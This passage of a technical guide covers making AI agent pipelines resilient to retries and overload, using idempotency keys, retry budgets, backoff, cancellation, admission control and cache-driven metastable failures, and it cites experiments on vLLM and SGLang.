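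The harness can instead calculate the key from the request's contents, but then rewording the request changes the key. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the approximate time. An email would therefore get a new key if one word changed, if a replacement agent sent it, or if the agent retried it a little later.

Content-based keys can also block actions that the task needs. Trofimov and Novikov examined 30 recorded runs in which an agent did harm while recovering from a partly completed block of code. Such keys would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of these runs. They would also have matched necessary actions in 30 runs, for example when an agent had emptied a shopping cart and needed to add the same product again.

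#### How the description of a key affects the choice

Even when the right key is visible, an agent may not use it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) reports 1,728 decisions, collected in October 2026, from OpenAI models facing a simulated timeout. The four tasks were to start a software build, open an issue, publish a release and post a review comment. In 960 of the decisions, the prompt included the original key and a statement that reusing it was safe. Most of these prompts also included a second key that offered no protection, and the researchers varied only its description. The table shows the first 160 decisions by GPT-5.6 Luna.

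| Description of the second key | Reused the original key | Retried with the second key | Left the action unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

With three new wordings of each description, Luna reused the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the second key was described as some kind of "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when it was described as a neutral "key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time in the first test. In the other 768 decisions, Terra and the older GPT-5.4 were given no key, and the order of the options varied. Both models retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first.

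These results cannot show how often agents choose the wrong key in real use. The models had reasoning switched off and made a single decision, and waiting gave them no new information. The researchers also chose the misleading wording. But the results are a good reason not to leave the choice to the model.

Li recommends that the harness set one key for each intended action and replace any different key the model supplies on a retry. In the price pipeline, the key could combine the buyer's request number with the step, such as "request 4812, send recommendation". It would stay the same even if the agent rewrote the email or the orchestrator gave the job to another agent. The plan must define in advance which actions should happen once, which is easy for one email per request but harder when an agent decides its own steps.

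### Record, undo and resume

Keys prevent duplicate actions, but they do not show whether an action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, separated the two problems by injecting faults into a system that runs agents' tool calls. The full system recorded each action before sending it, used keys, and checked the target after a crash. It repeated no actions in 200 trials with a crash or repeated request, while simpler versions repeated 117. With the checks switched off, the system still repeated no actions, but it could not establish the outcome in any of the 100 trials where the crash came just after the action. The full system, which also kept tamper-evident records, handled about one-seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest version.

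After a crash, the harness can use such a record to decide what is safe to do. Under the rules in *Agent libOS*, an action with no record was never sent. If the record shows that sending had not started, the harness can drop the action. If sending may have started, the outcome stays unknown until the service confirms it.

After a duplicate action, a compensating action can reverse it, for example by refunding a second charge. The repair is often incomplete, since the customer was still charged twice for a while and a sent email can't be recalled. Compensating also requires knowing exactly which actions took effect. In Trofimov and Novikov's sample, three recoveries emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the agent started. A harness should therefore undo only what its own record shows the agent created.

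Resuming from a checkpoint has a similar weakness, because restoring an agent's saved state does not undo its actions in outside systems. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a simulated bank transfer, then restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent generated a new reference number when it repeated the transfer, so the bank accepted the duplicate in all ten trials. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect only once. They propose keeping a log outside the agent and returning the recorded result when a restored agent repeats an action, but they have not yet built this.

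*Nexus* (2026) tested a log of finished steps together with an outside service that recognised repeated keys. The experiment stopped an agent just after the service had completed the third of six steps, then restarted it. With both protections in place, none of the six runs repeated an action. Over all 24 runs, which included three setups with less protection, the service recorded 174 actions where 144 would have been enough. Every run still produced the correct final output, so a test that checked only the output would have missed the 30 repeats.

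## Limit retries

Idempotency keys make a retry safe to send, but each retry still takes capacity from the component that receives it. To limit that load, a team has to decide which errors to retry, which layer retries them, how long to wait before each retry and how many retries to allow in total.

### Retry only errors that may go away

Some requests fail no matter how often a client resends them. AWS's *Retry behavior*, which documents the rules in Amazon's client libraries, separates these failures from those worth retrying. The table combines its classes with the overload advice in Google's *Handling Overload*.

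| Error | Retry? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection, timeout or general server error | Yes, after a short wait, if the action is safe to repeat | The fault often clears within milliseconds |
| Rate limit | Yes, after a longer wait | The server needs time to regain capacity |
| Overload on a few of a service's servers | Yes, immediately | The retry will probably reach a different server |
| Overload on most of the servers | No | The retry would probably meet the same overload |
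| Malformed request, missing permission or missing resource | No | The same request will fail again |

A harness should check the specific error code before the general HTTP status. Statuses in the 400s normally mean a problem with the request, and those in the 500s a problem with the server, but AWS clients retry a 400 error with the code "RequestTimeout". The last row also has exceptions. The Amazon Builders' Library points out that a client error can turn into a success as new data spreads between servers, so an agent that looks up a document just after another agent has saved it may get "not found" once and then succeed.

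A client cannot see how many of a service's servers are overloaded, so Google's servers estimate this from retry counts. Each attempt carries a count of the client's earlier tries, and each server keeps a tally of recent counts. If a server must refuse a request and its tally contains many retries, other servers are probably refusing work too, so the server returns "overloaded; don't retry". This method depends on having many servers. A team with a single model server has nowhere else to send the request, so an immediate retry makes little sense.

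### Let one layer retry

Nested retries multiply, as the 27 attempts per search in the price pipeline showed. Amazon therefore usually retries at a single point in the stack. Amazon Builders' Library warns that retrying at the top can waste work that lower layers have already completed. Google retries in the layer immediately above the one that refuses the request. If that layer runs out of attempts, it returns either a "don't retry" error or a simpler answer produced without the failed component.

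In the price pipeline, either the client library or the harness could do this job, but the harness is the better choice because it has access to the task's deadline and can count retries across several agents. The team would set the client library to one attempt and remove the orchestrator's automatic second delegation. The model's retries are harder to limit because no setting stops it from searching again, and every layer below it treats a reworded search as a new call.

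In September 2026, Uber described a scheme called "error ownership", which enforces the single-layer rule across many services. In its example, seven services, A to G, form a chain in which each service calls the next once per request, and service D starts to fail. The table shows how many requests each service then receives, relative to normal.

| Retry rule | B | C | D to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every service retries once | 2 | 4 | 8 |
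| Every service has a 10% retry budget | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| Only C retries, with a 10% budget | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

Under error ownership, when D generates an error, its direct caller, C, may retry within its budget. If the retry also fails, C returns the error to B. B does not retry, because the error did not start in C, and neither does A. The load on D and everything after it rises by at most 10%.

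B's call to C fails in either case, so B cannot reliably tell whether C caused the error or only passed it on. Each service could translate the error codes it receives so that its callers know where a failure began. Uber judged this impractical because its services have many callers and dependencies, and the paths between them keep changing. It built the distinction into shared infrastructure instead. According to an illustration at the top of the post, the scheme stopped 9.5 million spurious requests, but this total does not measure how much the scheme shortened or prevented outages.

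Uber also calculates that C loses little by being the only service that retries. With a 1% error rate, one retry reduces failures to 0.01%. This assumes the retry fails no more often than the first attempt, which is reasonable for random faults but not for an overload. The calculation also holds only for error rates below 10%, because the retry budget runs out above that.

When a research agent reports failure, an orchestrator has the same problem as B. If the report names the search tool as the source of the failure, the harness can block a second delegation, which would only send more searches to the same tool.

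### Wait longer after each failure

A client that retries immediately gives an overloaded server no time to recover. With exponential backoff, the maximum wait doubles after each failure, usually up to a cap. Jitter is a random part of the wait, which keeps clients that failed together from returning together. AWS uses this formula:

wait = random number between 0 and 1 × min(20 seconds, base × 2^r)

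Here, r is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. The base is one second for rate limits and 50 milliseconds for other temporary errors. After a rate-limit error, the first retry therefore comes within one second and the next within two more seconds. AWS scheduled these rules to become the default in its libraries in November 2026.

Without jitter, 1,000 clients that fail together would also retry together. Google warns that even a brief network fault can set off waves of retries that amplify themselves. But jitter helps only if it spreads the retries over enough time for the component to handle them. If 50 searches in the price pipeline fail together, the search tool needs about 15 seconds to absorb their retries with its spare capacity, so spreading them over 50 milliseconds would hardly help.

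Backoff alone is not enough in a long outage because, according to the Amazon Builders' Library, clients keep retrying at a constant rate once they have all reached the maximum delay. Amazon usually limits the number of retries as well. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends setting a maximum number of retries or a maximum elapsed time to keep backlogs from causing metastable failures.

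Scheduled jobs need jitter too. If 30 pipelines all start at 9:00 on Monday, they can overload a shared tool before anything has failed. Amazon gives each machine a fixed offset instead of a new random one each time, because an overload that recurs in the same pattern is easier to trace.

### Follow the server's waiting time

A server can often predict better than its clients when it will have capacity. It can send a Retry-After header, which specifies how long the client should wait. Clients differ in how closely they follow it. When the header comes from one of Amazon's own services, Amazon's clients wait at least as long as their normal backoff and at most five seconds longer. If a service specified 60 seconds after a rate-limit error, the client would make its first retry within six seconds. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Python client gives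 up if the wait would exceed 120 seconds.

A harness should compare the wait that the model server specifies with the time left for the task. Each research agent in the price pipeline has about 90 seconds for waits and one further search. The harness can therefore accept a wait of 30 seconds, but if the server specifies three minutes, it should report the failure immediately so that the orchestrator can continue with three prices. The harness should also add its own jitter to the specified wait. AWS leaves this out because it expects its servers to vary the times they send, but other servers may send the same time to every client.

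### Set a budget for all retries together

Limiting retries per call does not keep the total load low. If every search in the price pipeline may make three attempts, a full outage still triples the load. A retry budget has little effect when failures are rare but stops most retries when they are common.

Google combines the two limits. A request gets up to three attempts, but a client retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. When a data centre refuses most of its traffic, the three-attempt limit alone lets the load grow to almost three times normal, while adding the 10% limit keeps it to about 1.1 times. Google reasons that clients need few retries if only a few servers are overloaded. It also suggests a simpler limit, such as 60 retries a minute for each process.

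Other budgets use a token bucket, which retries drain and successful requests refill. In AWS's version, the bucket starts with 500 tokens. A retry uses 5 tokens after a rate-limit error and 14 after any other temporary error. A successful retry returns the tokens it used, and a request that succeeds the first time adds one. In a complete outage, the client can send 35 of the 14-token retries before the bucket has too few tokens for another.

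According to AWS, the bucket begins to drain when about 22% of requests fail, or about 32% if the failures are rate-limit errors. These figures match the number of tokens each retry uses if each attempt fails independently. If the same requests fail on all three attempts, each request uses 28 tokens, and the bucket begins to drain when only about 3.4% of requests fail (1 in 29). A few agents that keep sending requests that cannot succeed could therefore use up the retries that other agents need.

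#### Apply a 10% budget to the price pipeline

The pipeline makes 200 searches a minute, so a 10% budget allows 20 retries a minute and limits the load to 220. That is well below the search tool's capacity of 400, so the pipeline now passes the test for recovery. The table compares this budget, combined with a limit of one retry per search, to a single layer that allows three attempts without a budget. Its figures apply if attempts fail independently.

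| Share of attempts that fail | Attempts a minute with the budget | Searches that still fail | Attempts a minute without it | Searches that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 210 | 0.25% | 211 | 0.01% |
| 20% | 220 | 12% | 248 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 220 | 100% | 600 | 100% |

In the middle row, 12% of searches still fail with the budget in place, so a research agent that makes five searches has a 47% chance of losing at least one, compared with 4% without the budget. The team could choose a larger budget, since Google's 10% is meant for services with many servers. A 50% budget would limit the load to 300 attempts a minute and cover nearly all the retries in the middle row. That would be safe only if the tool could handle more than 300 searches a minute during recovery. If the tool's capacity fell below 200, no retry budget would be enough, because first attempts alone would overload it.

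The budget also has to cover all agents together. Each research agent makes only five searches, so a 10% budget for each agent would allow it half a retry. A separate token bucket for each agent would allow too many retries. Even if all five searches fail three times, the agent uses only 140 of its 500 tokens, and the next agent starts with a full bucket. The pipeline would send 600 attempts a minute, the same as with no budget. A gateway that all the agents use can keep one count for them.

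A retry budget's guaranteed minimum also needs checking in a small pipeline, because it may be too high to limit retries. *Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) describes the default budget in Finagle, Twitter's library for calls between services, which allows retries for 20% of requests plus at least 10 retries a second. The minimum keeps retries available when traffic is so low that the percentage would round down to zero. But it allows 600 retries a minute, and the price pipeline would never send more than 400 with three attempts per search.

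Finally, a retry budget limits only the searches that the harness counts as retries. If the orchestrator delegates every failed task to a new agent, the new searches count as first attempts. The 200 searches become 400, the budget grows with them, and the maximum rises to 440, above the tool's capacity. The harness should therefore count repeated delegations as retries, along with searches that the model rewords after an error.

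### An overloaded model server that retries kept down

A model call takes much longer than a database query and can waste much more work if the client gives up. Zhang and Wang tested how retries affect vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on a single H100 graphics processor. They mainly wanted to know whether vLLM would recover if it stopped working on each attempt as soon as the client abandoned it.

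They first measured each model's capacity, the highest rate at which the engine could serve it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this was 2.78 calls a second. Prompts averaged 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and answers about 400. At roughly half of capacity, a typical call finished in 4.5 seconds.

In the main experiment, calls arrived at 0.6 times capacity for two minutes, at 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then at 0.6 again for 12 minutes. Clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds, waited between 0.25 and 3 seconds, and sent the same prompt again, up to three times.

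The pulse exceeded capacity by 170% for 107 seconds, which left about 182 seconds of work in the queue. A call that arrived then could not finish within 120 seconds, so its client would make all four attempts. Without cancellation, the engine would eventually carry out each one. The calculated load was therefore 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times capacity, and the measured load was between 2.33 and 2.47 times capacity.

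Without retries, the engine would have 0.4 of its capacity free after the pulse and could clear the backlog in 182 / 0.4 = 455 seconds. The results agree with both calculations. The table shows how many calls that arrived after the pulse received a complete answer within 14 minutes, and whether normal service returned during the 12 minutes after the pulse.

| Retries | Cancellation | Qwen2.5-7B: calls answered | Qwen2.5-7B: recovery | Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B |
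|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0% | None | 0% answered, no recovery |
| On | On | 13–15% | None | 28–38% answered, no recovery |
| Off | Off | 72–75% | After 480–540 seconds | Recovered |
| Off | On | 89–91% | After 360 seconds | Recovered |

Cancellation helped when clients did not retry. With retries on, it improved delivery but did not restore service in any run.

Recovery also depended on the size of the pulse. After a pulse of 1.5 times capacity, which left a backlog of only about 54 seconds, all three models recovered despite retries. At twice capacity, the backlog was about 107 seconds, close to the clients' deadline, and only Qwen2.5-7B failed to recover. Each model had only one run per pulse size, so the exact boundary is uncertain, but the results suggest that the retry loop starts when the wait approaches the client's timeout. If so, with a ten-minute timeout, the loop would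 start only when the backlog reached about ten minutes.

These numbers come from one version of vLLM on one type of processor. The prompts were random tokens, and all clients had the same deadline and retry rule. The clients were also open-loop, meaning they sent new calls on schedule whether or not the engine had answered earlier ones. An agent usually waits for one answer before making its next call, so a fixed number of agents would send less work as the engine slowed down. A pipeline that keeps accepting new requests is closer to the experiment.

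### Why cancellation was not enough

In the detailed traces of Qwen2.5-7B, every recorded cancellation reached vLLM within half a second of the client giving up. But the client soon retried, and the retry went to the back of the queue.

The queue held roughly 800 attempts, about as many as arrived in 120 seconds, so each attempt spent almost all its time waiting. When the engine did start a retry, it typically did so 0.2 to 0.5 seconds before the deadline, far too late for a call that normally needs several seconds. The client then gave up, vLLM cancelled the work, and the next retry joined the queue. Zhang and Wang describe this loop as consistent with their traces but don't claim to have proven it.

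Without cancellation, the engine completed work at 95–98% of its capacity, but for clients that had stopped waiting. With cancellation, it completed work at less than 1% of capacity, because it kept starting prompts and then dropping them. Attempts it later cancelled accounted for 84–85% of the prompt tokens it computed, or 79–81% when the researchers made it process prompts in smaller steps. At the larger step size, about half of this wasted work was already running on the GPU when the cancellation arrived, and vLLM could not stop it.

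Smaller steps reduced that share to about a quarter and raised delivery from 13–16% to 22–24%, but service still did not recover. Retries also did not benefit from work on earlier attempts. vLLM's prefix cache stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt so that the engine can reuse it. In these runs, the engine could reuse the computation for only the 2,000 tokens that all the prompts shared, and it had to process the other 10,000 or so again for each retry.

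#### The counter that missed the wasted work

An operator might not notice this waste, because vLLM's prompt-token counter adds a prompt's tokens only when the model produces the first output token of the response. If the client gives up before then, the counter never includes them. Over the traced runs, it left out 47–50% of computed prompt tokens at the larger step size and 34–38% at the smaller one. In the last four minutes at the larger step size, it left out 86–94%.

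Zhang and Wang compared this counter with a second one, which records prompts as the engine admits them, and found the same gap on all three models. After the pulse, the first counter read between a fifth and two-thirds lower than the second. A system that adds or removes servers based on the first counter could misclassify a fully occupied engine as having spare capacity. Operators can watch both counters and treat a growing gap as a warning.

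### Compare what the remedies deliver

Zhang and Wang put a proxy, a program that forwards requests, between the clients and vLLM to test several controls. One was a 10% retry budget, which refused excess retries and sent a Retry-After time with each refusal. Another was coalescing, which attaches a retry to the execution already running for the same call. The retrying client receives that execution's answer from the beginning, and the engine does no extra work.

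The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Later calls" are those that arrived at least two minutes after the pulse. The rows come from different groups of runs, so small differences between them mean little.

| Control | Service recovered | Pulse calls answered | Later calls answered within 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% | 0% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% | 78–82% |
| Retry budget with cancellation | Yes | 51–53% | 99% |
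| Coalescing | Yes | 100% | 83–90% |
| Coalescing, with cancellation after 10 seconds | Yes | 100% | 89% |

The budget restored service by refusing about 94% of retries, but did not help the calls from the pulse. With coalescing, every call was answered, though nearly half of the pulse calls and some later ones took more than 120 seconds. The other two models showed the same pattern.

Cancellation became useful once the budget had limited retries. More of the later calls then received an answer in time, probably because the engine no longer had to finish its backlog of abandoned work. Immediate cancellation was harmful when combined with coalescing, because it removed the execution before the retry could attach to it. The proxy therefore attached no retries, and service did not recover.

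Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling solved this, since clients in those runs always returned within three seconds. The proxy therefore never cancelled anything, so the experiment does not show how well the delay works when clients leave for good.

#### Limit the queue or serve the newest calls first

Queue limits gave mixed results. When vLLM refused any request that would leave more than 100 waiting or running, service recovered as early as the study's definition of recovery allowed, but only 41% of pulse calls received an answer, fewer than with no control. With a limit of 338, about as many calls as the engine can complete in 120 seconds, service recovered in only half of the runs.

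With a limit of 100 at the proxy and immediate cancellation, service recovered when the proxy forwarded the newest calls first. A new call still has most of its 120 seconds left, while the oldest call in the queue is about to expire. With this ordering, 93–94% of pulse calls received an answer, though many were late. Service did not recover when the proxy forwarded calls in order of arrival, or when it refused attempts predicted to miss their deadline.

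Across all 137 runs, service recovered only when the proxy created executions more slowly than the engine could complete them. Counting attempts distinguished less clearly between runs that recovered and runs that didn't, because a retry attached to an existing execution counts as an attempt but creates no new execution. A team that uses coalescing should therefore monitor executions as well as attempts.

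#### Choose between timely and complete answers

The right control depends on whether a late answer is still useful. A tool that suggests text while someone types would do better with a retry budget and cancellation, which keep new calls fast but drop some old ones. An agent halfway through a long task may not be able to continue without its answer, so it benefits more from coalescing.

In the price pipeline, each model call gets two attempts of 75 seconds each. If the second attempt joins the first, the call gets one wait of up to 150 seconds instead of two chances to finish in 75. That helps as long as the research agent stays within its seven minutes. Once the orchestrator stops waiting for the agent, no retry will come, so the harness should cancel the execution.

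A pipeline can also combine coalescing with a retry budget, which works better if the proxy looks for a running execution before it checks the budget. When the proxy checked the budget first, it refused more than 1,100 retries in each run, and over half of those could have joined an execution that was still running. In the main test, between 77 and 146 of the later calls never received an answer. When the proxy looked for a running execution first, it refused no retries, and every call from the pulse onward received an answer.

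To attach a retry to a running execution, the proxy has to recognise it. Zhang and Wang found that OpenAI's Python client numbers its retries but does not give each call a unique identifier. The client resends any header the caller adds, so the harness can supply an identifier in a header. If several proxies share the traffic, they also need to share their records of running executions, or a retry may reach a proxy that has no record of the first attempt.

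## Limit how much work the pipeline accepts

A retry budget does not help when first attempts alone overload the price pipeline, for example when buyers send too many requests. The team then has to limit how much work the pipeline accepts, which engineers call admission control.

Rejecting excess work is usually better than accepting everything and working through it slowly. AWS describes a tipping point beyond which more load lowers goodput, the rate of requests completed successfully and soon enough to be useful, because accepting requests, queueing them and switching between them all add delay.

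### Set limits with Little's law

Little's law relates the amount of work in progress to how fast it arrives and how long it takes. Over a long period in which work leaves as fast as it arrives,

work in progress = arrival rate × average time in the system

The table applies this to the price pipeline, which starts 40 research sessions a minute. The session times are examples.

| Work | Arrivals a minute | Time each takes | In progress |
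|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, normal day | 200 | 1 second | 3.3 |
| Searches, slow tool | 200 | 6 seconds | 20 |
| Research sessions, normal day | 40 | 2 minutes | 80 |
| Research sessions, slow model server | 40 | 5 minutes | 200 |

A slow component therefore fills the pipeline even when no extra requests arrive. The seven-minute limit on research caps the number of sessions in the last row at 280, provided the harnesses stop their agents at the deadline.

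A concurrency limit caps how many requests run at once. The search tool can complete 400 one-second searches a minute, so about seven at a time keep it fully busy. If searches slow to six seconds, a limit of seven lets through only 70 a minute, which gives the tool a chance to recover. A rate limit of 400 a minute would not reduce the load, because the pipeline sends only 200 searches a minute.

The other searches have to wait or fail. A bounded queue holds up to a fixed number of them and refuses the rest. If a search times out after ten seconds and takes one second to run, it can wait at most nine seconds, so the longest useful queue at full capacity is 60 searches. If capacity falls to 150 a minute, only about the first 22 will finish in time. A limit on waiting time adapts to this change, unlike a limit on queue length. Zhang and Wang's length limits on vLLM's queue gave similarly mixed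 results.

To limit requests at the pipeline's entrance, the team needs to know which component will run out of capacity first. Agarwal and colleagues divide each component's capacity by the number of times a request uses it. The search tool can handle 400 calls a minute and each request makes 20, so it can support 20 requests a minute. If the model server can handle 300 calls a minute and each request makes 25, it can support only 12 requests a minute, which becomes the limit for the whole pipeline.

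These averages can mislead because requests vary in how much compute they use, which is why Google warns against measuring capacity in queries per second. A model call with a long prompt can use far more compute than one with a short prompt. Model providers often cap requests and tokens separately, so a pipeline can hit the token limit while well below the request limit.

Some systems adjust the limit as they run. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that raises its concurrency limit in small steps while response times stay on target and halves it after an error or a slow period. In tests with ten or more simulated agents, 72–100% of agents failed without the proxy and 0–18% failed with it. With only a concurrency limit, 82% still failed in one scenario because the simulated agents could not recover from rate-limit errors or dropped connections. Most of the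 benefit came from the proxy's retries, so the tests are weak evidence for admission control by itself.

### Separate the pools and rank the work

A single limit for the whole pipeline does not stop one user from using all its capacity. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one busy customer or code repository can fill a shared queue while the total stays within its limit. Engineers prevent this with bulkheads, which are separate pools of capacity for separate kinds of work. The price pipeline could reserve some capacity for waiting buyers so that a large scheduled comparison cannot use all of the capacity.

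Agent pipelines also need separate pools of slots for agents that wait on each other. Suppose orchestrators and research agents share 20 slots, and 20 requests arrive together. The orchestrators take every slot and then wait for research agents that cannot start. No request makes progress until the deadlines pass.

Fixed pools waste capacity when one is idle. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives three priority classes 50%, 30% and 20% of a shared limit and lets each class borrow what the others leave unused. The system avoids strict priority, where lower classes wait until the highest is empty, because one customer with a constant backlog of urgent work could then block everyone else.

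Agarwal and colleagues use a different ranking for requests of equal importance. Their system first serves the request that has completed the most steps. A request that returns to a developer agent after a failed test goes ahead of newly arrived work, because one more step may finish it.

When slowing down is not enough, the pipeline has to shed load. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends rejecting the lowest-priority requests first and telling the caller. Callers who learn immediately that the pipeline is full can come back later, but without that notice they may resubmit the request.

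### Carry backpressure up to the orchestrator

In an agent pipeline, the orchestrator decides how much work to create, so backpressure has to reach it. Suppose the search tool's capacity falls to 150 searches a minute while the pipeline needs 200. The response could work like this:

1. The search tool refuses the excess searches and returns a "busy" error with a waiting time.
2. The research agents' harnesses hold back further searches and report the shortage to the orchestrator's harness.
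3. The orchestrator's harness allows each research agent three searches instead of five, which lowers the need to 120 a minute, or it starts fewer agents.
4. If the shortage gets worse, the entrance accepts fewer requests and tells the other buyers to try later.

Limiting how many agents run at once lowers peak load but does not reduce the total work. In *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant, the model's plan determines how many child agents a command needs, and the orchestrator runs at most eight at once, so a plan for 20 agents still runs all 20.

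If the signal stops at the harness, the harness waits and retries while the orchestrator continues as before. The pipeline still starts ten requests a minute, but the tool can serve only 7.5, so after ten minutes the tool is 25 requests behind. HiveMind's proxy deliberately hides errors like this, so the only effect on an agent is a longer call. That works well for a brief fault, but in a long shortage it deprives the orchestrator of information it needs.

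Waiting in the harness also blocks unrelated work. Kosorin and colleagues studied this in Temporal, a workflow engine that runs each step in one of a fixed number of worker slots. When a model provider rejects a call, the client library usually waits and retries while the step holds its slot. Moving the retries to a gateway has the same effect, because the step stays open until the gateway responds. One customer's rejected calls can then occupy slots that other customers need.

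The gate checks each call against a shared count of requests and tokens before sending it. If there is no room, the step ends, frees its slot and returns when a timer expires. In a test with six customers and a simulated provider, the gate reduced the share of calls refused from 23% to 4%. It also cut the 95th-percentile response time for high-priority calls from 3.5 seconds to 0.4 seconds, but successful calls fell by about 10%. The design relies on the provider's limits being known and fixed, and on no other program using the same account.

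The gate reduces the resources that waiting requests use, but not the amount of work the orchestrator creates. In *INFRAMIND*, Kabir, Zheng and Lou (2026) trained a planner that reduces this work by choosing the number of agents and their roles according to the load on the model servers and the time available. Before each call, a second component uses fresh load data to choose a model and how long it should reason.

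MasRouter chooses agents and models based only on the task. When the request rate rose twentyfold, no model's share of MasRouter's calls changed by more than 1.1 percentage points, so queues built up at the preferred models while others had spare capacity. On 500 mathematics questions with deadlines of 10 to 300 seconds, INFRAMIND answered 33.8% correctly and on time, compared with 20.4% for MasRouter.

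The experiments did not isolate the benefit of planning fewer agents, so some or all of the gain may come from better choices of model. On another benchmark, removing load data lowered the share of answers that were both correct and on time from 28.0% to 21.8%, but raised the share that were correct at any speed from 57.8% to 61.0%. A team that uses a provider's servers cannot see the queues on those servers, but INFRAMIND also improved timeliness using only recent response times and the share of the rate limit already in use.

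### Admit sessions, not calls

A limit on individual calls can refuse a call at any point in an agent's task, and if the task then fails, the work already done is wasted. Suppose an overloaded server refuses 5% of calls at random and the harness does not retry. A session with ten calls has a 60% chance of finishing, but one with 42 calls has a 12% chance. In the incident that led to HiveMind, 11 coding agents shared one account and three failed with connection errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens.

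Online shops have the same problem. In *Session-Based Admission Control*, Cherkasova and Phaal showed by simulation that an overloaded web server can complete far fewer sessions than its request rate suggests. Longer sessions, which were typically the ones that ended in a purchase, were the most likely to fail. The remedy is to accept a new session only if the server has room for all of it.

This matters even more for agents, because an open session uses memory between calls. *CONCUR* (2026) admits, pauses and resumes whole agents instead of individual model calls. It doesn't rely on a fixed limit on the number of agents, because their combined memory needs change as they alternate between model calls and tool use.

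The team running the pipeline usually has to limit incoming work itself, because the model provider has trouble identifying which calls belong to one agent. *SMetric* (2026) notes that requests to providers carry no session information and may pass through proxies that hide their source. The pipeline's own gateway can label each call with the agent that made it.

### How a ten-minute surge became a lasting failure

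*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) reports a metastable failure that needs no retries and comes from the way agents use the prefix cache. An agent resends its growing conversation with every call. In the recorded coding sessions used in the paper, 98% of the prompt repeated the previous call, so a call needs very little processing if the beginning of its prompt is still cached.

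The researchers replayed 216 recorded sessions on SGLang, a program for serving models. One H100 processor read the prompts and another generated the answers. An average of 3.3 new sessions arrived each minute, which the server handled easily. In one run, the arrival rate doubled for ten minutes and then returned to normal.

| Measure | No surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | About 0.2 seconds | Up to about 60 seconds |
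| Share of prompt tokens found in the cache | 95% | Down to 27% |
| Calls completed, relative to no surge | 100% | 80% |
| Goodput for sessions arriving in the next hour | 138 an hour | 17 an hour |

Goodput here counts only sessions that finished within four times their ideal duration and generated text at an acceptable speed. The server still completed 80% as many calls, but nearly all sessions were too slow. After a smaller surge of 33%, service recovered within 20 minutes.

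#### Follow the loop

The failure sustains itself in four steps:

1. The extra sessions slow down every call.
2. A session ends only after its last call, so sessions stay open longer while new ones keep arriving.
3. The combined context of all open sessions, called the working set, outgrows the cache, and the server discards the parts used least recently.
4. When an agent returns from a tool, the server must process much of its prompt again, which slows calls further.

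Little's law describes the second step. The test began with 42 open sessions and 3.3 arrivals a minute, which corresponds to about 13 minutes per session. If sessions take twice as long at the same arrival rate, 84 will be open, each with a conversation that needs space in the cache.

The cache fails quite suddenly. As the working set grew, the share of prompt tokens found in the cache declined from 95% to 80%, then dropped to about 30% when the working set reached roughly twice the cache's size. After arrivals doubled, the server, which could process at most about 31,000 prompt tokens a second, had to process 28,000–35,000 instead of 2,500.

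#### The population equation

Lu and colleagues model the number of open sessions, N, with the equation

dN/dt = λ − X(N)/K

The left side is how fast N changes. On the right, λ is the rate at which sessions arrive, X(N) is the rate at which the server completes calls when N sessions are open, and K is the average number of calls in a session, so X(N)/K is the rate at which sessions finish.

The recorded sessions average about 33 calls. If 3.3 sessions arrive each minute, the server must complete about 109 calls a minute to keep up. If it completes only 80% of that, about 2.6 sessions finish each minute, and the number of open sessions grows by about 40 an hour.

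When few sessions are open, adding more raises the finishing rate, X(N), because the server has spare capacity. Once the cache overflows, adding more lowers that rate. The finishing rate can therefore equal the same arrival rate at two values of N, the number of open sessions. The lower value is stable, so the system returns to it after a small disturbance. The upper value is a tipping point, above which sessions finish more slowly than they arrive. If a surge pushes N past it, N keeps growing even after the arrival rate returns to normal.

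#### Ending the leftover sessions

To test whether leftover sessions sustained the failure, the researchers added a ten-minute burst of short sessions at four times the normal arrival rate. When the burst ended, about 110 sessions were open, 65 of them from the burst. In one run they closed those 65 immediately, and service recovered within two minutes.

In the other run, the burst sessions continued until they finished, which took up to 25 more minutes. By then, ordinary sessions had accumulated because the server was slow. The cache recovered only briefly when the last burst session ended, and an hour after the burst the number of ordinary sessions was still growing. The backlog caused by the burst was enough to keep the failure going without the burst sessions themselves.

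#### Why utilisation gave little warning

Before the surge, the server used about a twelfth of its capacity for processing prompts. Queues were short and memory use looked moderate. An operator would reasonably have concluded that the server could handle several times the load.

But this spare capacity depended on the cache. When most prompts needed processing from the start, the work rose more than tenfold and used up the spare capacity. Common measures of memory use also leave out agents that are waiting for a tool, although those agents will soon need their cached conversations again. The size of the working set relative to the cache would have been a better warning.

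In simulations, arrivals had to fall far below the normal level before the system recovered. One simulated server ran at half its maximum sustainable load until arrivals quadrupled for ten minutes. After the surge, it recovered when arrivals fell to 10% of the maximum but not when they fell to 20%. A larger cache raised the load at which a server could recover, but surges could still cause the failure if the server ran out of cache before it ran out of capacity to generate answers.

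### An independent study of the same failure

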